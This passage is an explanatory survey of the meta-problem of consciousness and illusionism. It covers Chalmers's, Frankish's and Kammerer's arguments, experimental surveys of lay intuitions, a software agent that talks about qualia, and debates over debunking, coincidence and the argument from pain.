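Chalmers observes that people can fairly easily accept that objects lack the simple colour qualities they appear to have, but find it much harder to accept that pain lacks its hurtful quality. If the brain misrepresents both for similar reasons, something else must explain why people resist the claim about pain more.

In *Can you believe it?*, Kammerer introduced the problem of explaining why illusionism strikes people as wildly implausible and almost absurd. He called it the illusion meta-problem, and Chalmers calls it the resistance problem. Kammerer regards it as a neglected part of Frankish's illusion problem, and argues that neither Graziano's theory nor Pereboom's solves it. He is not trying to refute illusionism. He says its implausibility should not count against it if illusionists could show that their theory predicts that implausibility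 and had good independent reasons to believe the theory.

Kammerer's own solution, as Chalmers summarises it, starts from the claim that people think of an illusion of something as a state that affects them just as correctly perceiving it would, except that the thing is not there. A person who hallucinates a stove, for example, is in the state that seeing one would produce. But one effect of correctly perceiving a pain is a conscious experience. An illusion of pain would therefore have to include a conscious experience, so the idea that all conscious experience is an illusion sounds like a contradiction.

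Chalmers agrees that this explains some of the resistance, since critics often call illusionism incoherent. But people are just as unwilling to accept that nobody has conscious experiences, a claim that does not use the concept of illusion. He concludes that a deeper explanation is needed.

### Do most people find consciousness puzzling?

Chalmers assumes for now that problem intuitions are widespread, or at least have a widespread basis, but he calls this an empirical question. Gottlieb and Lombrozo's *Can Science Explain the Human Mind?* (2018) provides some evidence. In its first study, 317 people recruited online rated 46 mental phenomena, such as falling in love and reaching for objects, on a seven-point scale for whether science could one day fully explain them. Each person also rated the phenomena on one of six other features. The more a phenomenon was rated as involving a feeling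 that only the person having it could know, the less people thought science could explain it, with a correlation of −0.67 across the phenomena. This feature was the best predictor of doubt about science, while a phenomenon's complexity made almost no difference.

That feature combines a subjective feel with private access, so Gottlieb and Lombrozo separated them in a second study with 218 people. Private access, meaning that an outsider could guess at the experience but never truly know it, mattered most. Subjective feel predicted nothing further, although the ratings were so closely correlated that their effects are hard to separate. The result fits Frankish's later view that irreducible subjectivity is the core of what people believe about phenomenal properties.

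But the people in these studies were not especially pessimistic about science. In two later samples, of 317 people online and 299 Berkeley students, the average rating for whether science could fully explain the items was about 4.8, above the midpoint of 4. People thought science would have more trouble explaining private experiences than other things, which doesn't mean they thought science couldn't explain them.

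The philosopher Rodrigo Díaz asked about the hard problem more directly in *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* He told 58 people that every experience of pain involves activity in a particular region of the brain, and that every sample of water is made of H2O. 81% agreed that the brain activity fully explained the properties of pain, and 79% agreed that the feeling of pain just was that activity. They were about as willing to agree with the equivalent claims about water. A follow-up with 64 people gave similar percentages for pain, whether or not participants had read about the science first.

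Díaz then gave 60 other people a text that contrasted subjective feelings with objective brain processes and called the relation between them controversial. Agreement with the explanation fell to 47%, and agreement with the identity fell to 57%. When he asked for reasons, many of those who rejected the identity said only that neuroscience was incomplete, though his coders often disagreed about how to classify the answers. In a last study of 119 people, those who thought poorly of the science were more likely to report problem intuitions, but those who habitually attended to their own feelings were not significantly more or less likely to do so.

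Díaz concludes that problem intuitions are not widespread and that those that do occur arise from doubts about the science. He takes this to suggest that there is no hard problem. The first conclusion has better support than the second. His measure of attention to experience used statements such as "Being in touch with emotions is essential", which someone could endorse without having thought about how pain feels. Agreement was also much lower in the group that read about the contrast between feelings and brain processes than in the two earlier groups, so the answers may depend a good deal on how a researcher introduces the question.

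### Robots, ordinary words and variation

Other studies have tested whether people outside philosophy have the concept of phenomenal consciousness. In 2010 Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery asked philosophers and other people whether a simple robot called Jimmy could see red or feel pain. They later explained in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* that if it is obvious from experience that seeing red and feeling pain are both phenomenally conscious, everyone should treat the two alike. Most philosophers did, and said the robot could do neither. Other people tended to say that it could see red but not feel pain.

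Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019), in *No Problem*, extended the work with a cross-cultural study and argued that the concept is not widespread. According to Díaz, people in this study were also more willing to say that robots experience colour than that they feel pain. Chalmers's simpler explanation of the robot results is that people take "see red" to mean that the robot detects red things. Sytsma and Fischer, in *'Experience', Ordinary and Philosophical*, found that outside academic writing, people mostly use the word "experience" to refer to knowledge, sources of knowledge or public events. But people may think that a burn has a felt quality even if they have no general word for such qualities.

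In a survey of philosophers that Chalmers cites, 56% endorsed physicalism about the mind and 27% rejected it. He notes that a physicalist may still find dualism intuitive but think that other reasons outweigh the intuition.

*Explaining variation within the meta-problem* (Irvine, 2019) argues that such differences affect what a solution could look like. If problem intuitions come from basic systems that everyone shares, such as those that represent colour, it is hard to see how some people could lack them. Irvine thinks the causes are more likely to be things that vary between people, such as styles of thinking or entrenched values. These can be stable enough in one person to explain why some philosophers keep their intuitions through years of argument.

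Irvine thinks this is awkward for realists who hold that consciousness itself produces the intuitions. The more they attribute the intuitions to consciousness, the harder it is to explain how someone could be conscious and not find consciousness puzzling. Illusionists who appeal to deep features of introspection have a similar difficulty, but they can attribute more of the intuitions to causes that vary between people without giving up their view. The argument assumes that some people really lack the intuitions, and current surveys can't easily distinguish them from people who have the intuitions but reject them.

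### Programs that talk about qualia

Chalmers suggests testing solutions by building them. If a program with the proposed mechanism made reports like the ones people make, the mechanism would be a candidate solution. Buck Shlegeris made a first attempt, which Luke Muehlhauser described in a 2017 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Shlegeris wrote a small software agent that carried out processes Chalmers and Kammerer had proposed. It used a theorem prover, a program that works out what follows from a set of statements.

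The software agent in Shlegeris's *A software agent illustrating some features of an illusionist account of consciousness* can add 2 and 2. When asked whether two agents, Bob and Jane, have the same qualia for every colour, it answers that both the statement and its negation are possible. This resembles the human intuition that one person's green could be another's red. The agent shows that a simple mechanism can generate one such answer, but the human brain might produce it in a quite different way.

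Some philosophers have proposed that a machine's being puzzled about consciousness is a reason to think it is conscious. Chalmers advises caution, because this agent reproduces aspects of human reports but is so simple that most people would deny it is conscious.

Large language models can discuss consciousness far more fluently, but what they write is weak evidence for any particular solution. Their training text is full of people's puzzlement about consciousness, which a model could repeat without representing its own states at all. A better test would use a system trained on text with such discussions removed. Researchers could also alter the mechanism that a theory holds responsible for the puzzlement and see whether the system's statements changed as the theory predicted.

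### Could anyone tell which solution is right?

White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, doubts that any of this work will help decide between the main positions on the hard problem, which Frankish calls radical realism, conservative realism and illusionism. White argues that each allows a workable account of why people report being puzzled, and that nobody can tell which account is correct without first taking a side on the hard problem.

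Chalmers accepts that the meta-problem can cause trouble for particular theories, such as integrated information theory, which says that consciousness depends on how far a system integrates information. The theory implies that a computer simulation of a conscious system could have no integrated information and still make the same reports. Integration then seems inessential to producing those reports, which is some reason to doubt that it is the basis of consciousness. But a realist about consciousness can switch to another realist theory.

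White thinks Chalmers assumes too much when he narrows the range of possible solutions. Chalmers sets aside weak illusionism, the natural choice for conservative realists, partly because it does not explain why there is something it is like to be in pain. White replies that weak illusionism might still correctly explain people's reports. Only someone who already expects the meta-problem to shed light on the hard problem would rule it out for this reason.

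He also defends conservative realists against Frankish's charge that diet qualia have no content. They can say that the term refers to whatever radical realists pick out when attending to a pain, and deny only that this is intrinsic, ineffable and subjective. Frankish could reply, as he did to Schwitzgebel, that this may be only a quasi-phenomenal property.

Suppose neuroscientists discovered exactly how the burnt woman comes to say that no account of her nerves could explain her pain. Illusionists and realists could accept the same measurements and interpret them differently. An illusionist would say that the mechanism misrepresents a state of her brain as having a felt quality. A conservative realist would identify the felt quality with that state, and a radical realist might say that consciousness itself carries out one of the steps in the mechanism.

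## Chalmers's assessment of illusionism and the replies to it

Chalmers thinks a full account of why people find consciousness puzzling would challenge realists, though it would not force them and illusionists to agree. If scientists can explain why the burnt woman believes in the hurtfulness of her burn without mentioning any hurtfulness, her belief seems groundless. Chalmers thinks this is the best kind of argument for illusionism. He thinks realists can answer it, though not comfortably, and he rejects illusionism for the much simpler reason that people feel pain.

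### What Chalmers concedes

Chalmers has said since 1996 that he would be an illusionist if he were a materialist, and he thinks philosophers have explored the view too little. He finds strong illusionism implausible but disagrees with critics who call it incoherent. He thinks people are wrong when they judge, as they tend to, that they see a whole scene in sharp detail. Their mistake is a false judgement and doesn't require an experience of detail. Strong illusionists extend this to all experience, claiming that people judge that they have experiences when they have none.

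Chalmers agrees with Frankish that only strong illusionism could dissolve the hard problem, but for a different reason. Frankish argues that nothing is left of a felt quality once conservative realists remove its troublesome features, whereas Chalmers argues that the hard problem never depended on those features. If the hurtfulness of a burn turns out to be physical, and neither intrinsic nor ineffable, materialism is safe, but nobody has explained why being burnt is like anything at all. To get rid of that question, an illusionist has to deny that being burnt is like anything.

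A weak illusionist could try to avoid this by defining consciousness as whatever causes people's reports of it, which would make the hard problem an easy one. But Chalmers counts this as strong illusionism under another name, because the ordinary concept of a felt quality is not the concept of something that causes reports. Other weak illusionists keep the ordinary concept and say that it happens to pick out a physical state, as Balog does. Chalmers regards this as a familiar kind of materialism, which he has argued against elsewhere.

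The materialist David Papineau thinks Chalmers makes too much of the gap between physical and phenomenal concepts. In *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* (2019), he is glad that Chalmers attends to problem intuitions and does not simply attribute them to this gap, but complains that Chalmers later returns to his old emphasis on the gap.

### The debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief is unjustified because of how people came to hold it. Chalmers stated one about consciousness in his 1996 book without endorsing it, and Frankish used it in 2016 to argue for illusionism. If causes that have nothing to do with UFOs fully explain why people believe in UFOs, we have reason to discount the belief. On this argument, the same holds for felt qualities if they are non-physical, because even many opponents of physicalism accept that scientists could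 explain everything people say about their experiences without mentioning non-physical properties. The burnt woman's zombie twin would complain of the same raw, hurtful feel with the same conviction, but she would be wrong. Frankish concludes that what people say and believe about consciousness is no evidence that phenomenal properties exist.

This version threatens only those who think felt qualities are non-physical. In 2018 Chalmers set out a more general one:

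1. Some correct explanation of our beliefs about consciousness is independent of consciousness.
2. If there is such an explanation, those beliefs are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

The conclusion falls short of illusionism, since an unjustified belief can still be true. But anyone who accepted this conclusion would have little reason to keep believing in felt qualities. Philosophers have argued similarly against belief in God and in objective moral truths. These arguments all rest on the idea that if the explanation of a belief has nothing to do with what the belief is about, the believer could be right only by luck.

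### Beliefs about tables

Chalmers offers three replies and thinks any one of them can block the argument. The first is that when the woman thinks about how her burn feels, the feeling is part of her belief, so her zombie twin cannot have the same belief, even though it can say the same words. A topic-neutral theory would therefore explain what the woman is disposed to say without fully explaining what she believes, and the argument is about whether her beliefs are justified.

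He also denies that such a belief needs the right causes to be justified. In his view, the woman's belief is justified because she is acquainted with her pain, meaning that she is directly aware of it with no causal process in between. Learning what caused her belief would remove this justification only if it also showed that she was not acquainted with the pain. Matt Duncan (2023) likewise argues in *How You Know You're Conscious* that people can know consciousness exists even if the debunking arguments are sound.

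The last reply is about the word "independent". A neuroscientist could explain a man's belief that there is a table in front of him by describing his brain activity, without mentioning the table. The same activity could occur without a table, but his belief is well founded if a table caused the activity. A physicist's explanation might mention only particles, but some of those particles make up the table. To debunk the belief, one would have to show that the table neither causes nor makes up any part of the process that produces it. A topic-neutral solution to the meta-problem would not by itself show this about consciousness.

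This reply shows that solving the meta-problem would not be enough to debunk belief in felt qualities. But the comparison with tables makes the realist's position look stronger than it is. People can trace the light from a table to the eye and on into the brain, so they have good evidence that tables cause beliefs about tables. Nobody has traced a similar route from a felt quality to a report of it, unless the felt quality is one of the brain states that neuroscientists already describe. Chalmers returned to the subject in *Debunking arguments for illusionism about consciousness* (2020), one of three articles responding to commentaries on his 2018 paper.

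### The coincidence argument

Chalmers admits that his replies leave some discomfort. If most of the process that leads people to believe in consciousness can be explained without it, it seems strange that the belief should also be true. He turns this into a second argument for illusionism:

1. There is an explanation of our intuitions about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
2. If there is, and the intuitions are correct, their correctness is a coincidence.
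3. Their correctness is not a coincidence.
4. So the intuitions are not correct.

The intuitions in question are dispositions to judge and speak, so the reply that feelings are part of beliefs doesn't help. Appealing to acquaintance doesn't help either, because the argument is about whether the intuitions would be correct only by coincidence, not whether they are justified. That leaves the reply about tables.

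The worry is most serious for epiphenomenalists, who think that consciousness has no effects. Chalmers quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who complained in 2008 that on this view the part of Chalmers that writes philosophy papers would write the same papers in a zombie world. That part would have no valid reason for writing them, and in the actual world the papers would "just happen to be perfectly right".

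Chalmers thinks the most promising answer is realizationism, the view that consciousness underlies the processes that produce the intuitions and so helps to cause them. In the version that attracts him, consciousness plays this causal role wherever information in the brain is available for reasoning and report. A dualist could say consciousness acts on the brain. A panpsychist, who thinks consciousness is present in the basic constituents of matter, could say it underlies physical processes everywhere. Some materialists could also accept realizationism, for example by holding that consciousness is a biological process that carries out the brain's computations.

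If one of these views is true, people believe in consciousness partly because they are conscious. But the same pattern of processing could apparently have run on something other than consciousness, in creatures who would have had the same intuitions and been wrong. So it still seems lucky that the processing in human beings runs on consciousness. Chalmers finds similar luck in the view that laws of nature merely link experiences to brain processes, since under different laws people might have felt pleasure whenever they screamed and complained of pain.

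### Attempts to remove the luck

Pautz (2020), in *Consciousness and Coincidence*, doubts that the mere possibility of the same processing without consciousness creates a problem. If pain is identical with a carbon-based brain state, creatures with silicon brains could run the same computations and make the same reports without being in pain. But they would have a silicon state that served them just as well. The difference between the two states would be trivial, and it is no remarkable coincidence that human brains contain carbon.

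Pautz thinks a real coincidence arises for people who accept three claims: that experiences are distinct from physical and functional states, that only physical causes affect the physical world, and that experiences give people reasons by their very nature. The taste of rotten flesh, for example, is in itself a reason to want the taste to stop. Suppose the laws linking brains to experiences had made oranges taste like rotten flesh. Brains would work as they do now, so people would still eat oranges eagerly and say how good they were. In the actual world, people's behavior generally fits the reasons their experiences give them, and Pautz asks why the laws produce this fit. He calls this the normative harmony problem. Even if the laws were necessary, the fit would still have no explanation.

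Someone who identifies pain with a brain state avoids the problem, since there are no longer two things to match. But it is hard to see how a pattern of neural activity could be bad by its nature. Pautz expects identity theorists to say instead that pain is bad because of how people respond to it, roughly because they want it to stop. Many people would object that they want pain to stop because it is bad.

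In *The Phenomenal Powers View and the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Mørch tries to remove the luck by connecting feelings more tightly to their effects. She argues that pain makes people try to avoid it because of how it feels. If pain has any causal power at all, she says, we cannot conceive of it making someone pursue it, unless some other motive interferes. By contrast, we can easily conceive of a billiard ball passing through other balls instead of pushing them.

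Mørch then has to extend this from avoiding pain to being puzzled by it. Drawing on the philosopher Harold Langsam, she suggests that a felt quality, when a person attends to it, makes that person believe that it exists and has a certain nature. If that nature seems very unlike anything physical, the person will find it puzzling. Mørch admits that this connection is less clear than the one between pain and avoidance. She also sees no way to rule out other causes of the same intuitions except by denying that anything non-phenomenal has causal powers, which leads to panpsychism. Frankish had already complained that such views allow consciousness to have effects only by making all physical causation phenomenal.

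Illusionists think the intuitions are false, so they have no coincidence to explain and don't need the extra metaphysics. Their view is clearly simpler on this point, and to justify that metaphysics, realists need strong independent grounds for believing in felt qualities.

### The argument from pain

Chalmers thinks everyone has such grounds:

1. At least some of the time, people feel pain.
2. Strong illusionism implies that nobody ever feels pain.
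3. So strong illusionism is false.

Chalmers thinks it is more obvious that people feel pain than that any philosophical theory is true, including the theories that lead people to illusionism. He compares this reasoning to G. E. Moore's argument for the existence of an external world, in which Moore pointed to his own hands.

An illusionist might reject the second premise. Frankish accepts that the burnt woman is in pain in the functional sense, and Closer To Truth summarises him as accepting that conscious experiences are real. Chalmers thinks illusionists should not reply this way. In his view, people find it obvious that they feel pain in the phenomenal sense, so an illusionist who accepts that they do faces the hard problem again. If Chalmers were an illusionist, he would say that nobody has ever felt pain. On that view, brains register the state of the body, evaluate it negatively and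 prepare to change it, and the feeling is only something that a misleading inner model represents.

The argument works only if "feel pain" means the same thing in both premises. People do feel pain in Frankish's functional sense, and illusionism is compatible with that. Illusionism does imply that nobody feels pain in the phenomenal sense, so on that reading the argument depends entirely on whether people do.

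Chalmers imagines how the debate would continue. The illusionist points out that illusionism predicts people will find it obvious that they feel pain. The realist agrees, but says that the evidence against illusionism is the pain itself, not the fact that people find it obvious. The illusionist denies that this is genuine evidence. Chalmers admits that the illusionist has the more interesting side of the conversation and that the realist is "foot-stamping", but still thinks the realist is right.

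Kammerer (2022), in *How can you be so sure?*, argues that defenders of the realist argument cannot claim the kind of support its crucial premise needs without begging the question against illusionism. Chalmers's imagined debate shows why this charge is serious. Both sides predict that the woman will be convinced she feels pain, so her conviction doesn't favor either of them, and appealing to the felt pain itself assumes that illusionism is false.

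A realist could reply that an argument can give someone good reason to believe its conclusion even if it would never persuade an opponent. Moore's appeal to his hands, for example, would not have persuaded a determined sceptic. But this defence gives the illusionist no reason to reconsider. Evgeny Loginov also discusses the comparison with Moore in *Illusionism, Moore, and Chalmers* (2024).

### Is felt pain a datum?

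Realists often say that felt qualities are data, which a theory must explain rather than deny. In his reply to commentators, Frankish says that this begs the question too. He thinks that a theory should explain what we call conscious experience, and that researchers should leave open whether it involves felt qualities or only the illusion of them. He suspects that some people are reluctant to test their intuition because they fear losing their sense of self or their sympathy for others who suffer, and he thinks these fears are misplaced. Balog disagrees and argues that illusionism undermines the moral concerns of its own adherents.

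Frankish accepts that people's reports of their experiences are data, but scientists have to interpret and evaluate them, and the best explanation of a report may be that it is mistaken. He thinks realists can put felt pain beyond doubt only by claiming a kind of access to it that excludes error. No causal process could provide such access, because any causal process can go wrong. Realists therefore need acquaintance, which Chalmers describes as a basic relation between a subject and every phenomenal property she has.

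Frankish argued with his representational zombie that a feeling can affect thought only through a fallible representation. If so, he objects, acquaintance and the certainty it provides could make no difference to what anyone thinks or says. He also thinks that people's reactions and associations affect what their experiences seem to be like. If the woman panics about her burn, for instance, it may seem to hurt more. An acquaintance theorist could say that panic changes only her judgement about the pain, but then what an experience is like could regularly differ from what she thinks it is like.

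Frankish's last complaint is about the subject who is supposed to be acquainted with the pain. Cognitive scientists say that information is available to a person when her brain has made it widely available for controlling thought and action, which requires representation. Acquaintance seems to require a subject who exists before any of this happens. Frankish calls this intrinsic subjectivity, a point of view that something has just by being what it is. He finds the idea so mysterious that he thinks researchers should explore whether it is an illusion produced by introspection, though he does not claim that it is incoherent.

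These objections work best against realists who claim that introspection is infallible. Moore needed only to be more certain of his hands than of the sceptic's premises. A realist can likewise admit that introspection might be wrong and still find "people feel pain" more certain than any premise in the case for illusionism. The disagreement is then about how much weight to give the obviousness of pain, when both realism and illusionism predict that it will seem obvious.

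Some illusionists are less cautious than Frankish about coherence. In *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, Shabasson (2024) turns a common complaint about illusionism against realists. He says that most philosophers think phenomenal consciousness consists of both the experience and the subject's awareness and knowledge of what it is like. He argues that four realist pictures of consciousness are all incoherent.

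### The hard meta-problem

Frankish (2019) returns to Chalmers's meta-problem in *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*. If scientists explain all our intuitions about consciousness in topic-neutral terms, realists will say that consciousness itself still has to be explained. Frankish replies that realists must then say what could justify their continued confidence that consciousness exists, which he calls the hard meta-problem. He thinks an answer would require substantial metaphysical commitments, probably to either a non-physical mind or intrinsic subjectivity, and that it is far less extravagant to conclude that the meta-problem was the only problem.

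Frankish describes the intuitions as "explained away", and Chalmers would object to the word "away". Scientists can explain why a man believes there is a table in front of him without giving him any reason to stop believing it. In replying to the debunking argument, Chalmers also tries to say what would justify the realist's confidence. But his replies rely on acquaintance, or on consciousness playing a hidden part in the brain's workings, and Frankish thinks commitments of this sort are not worth accepting.

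Conservative realists can offer a simpler answer that doesn't require a non-physical mind. If the hurtfulness of the burn is a state of the woman's brain, and that state causes her to believe that the burn hurts, then her belief is about as well founded as a belief about a table. Marcelino Botin, in *A posteriori Russellian physicalism*, doubts that the usual versions of this view can explain why people think there is a hard problem, and proposes a different physicalist account. Frankish would object, as he does to diet qualia, that such a brain state may be only quasi-phenomenal.
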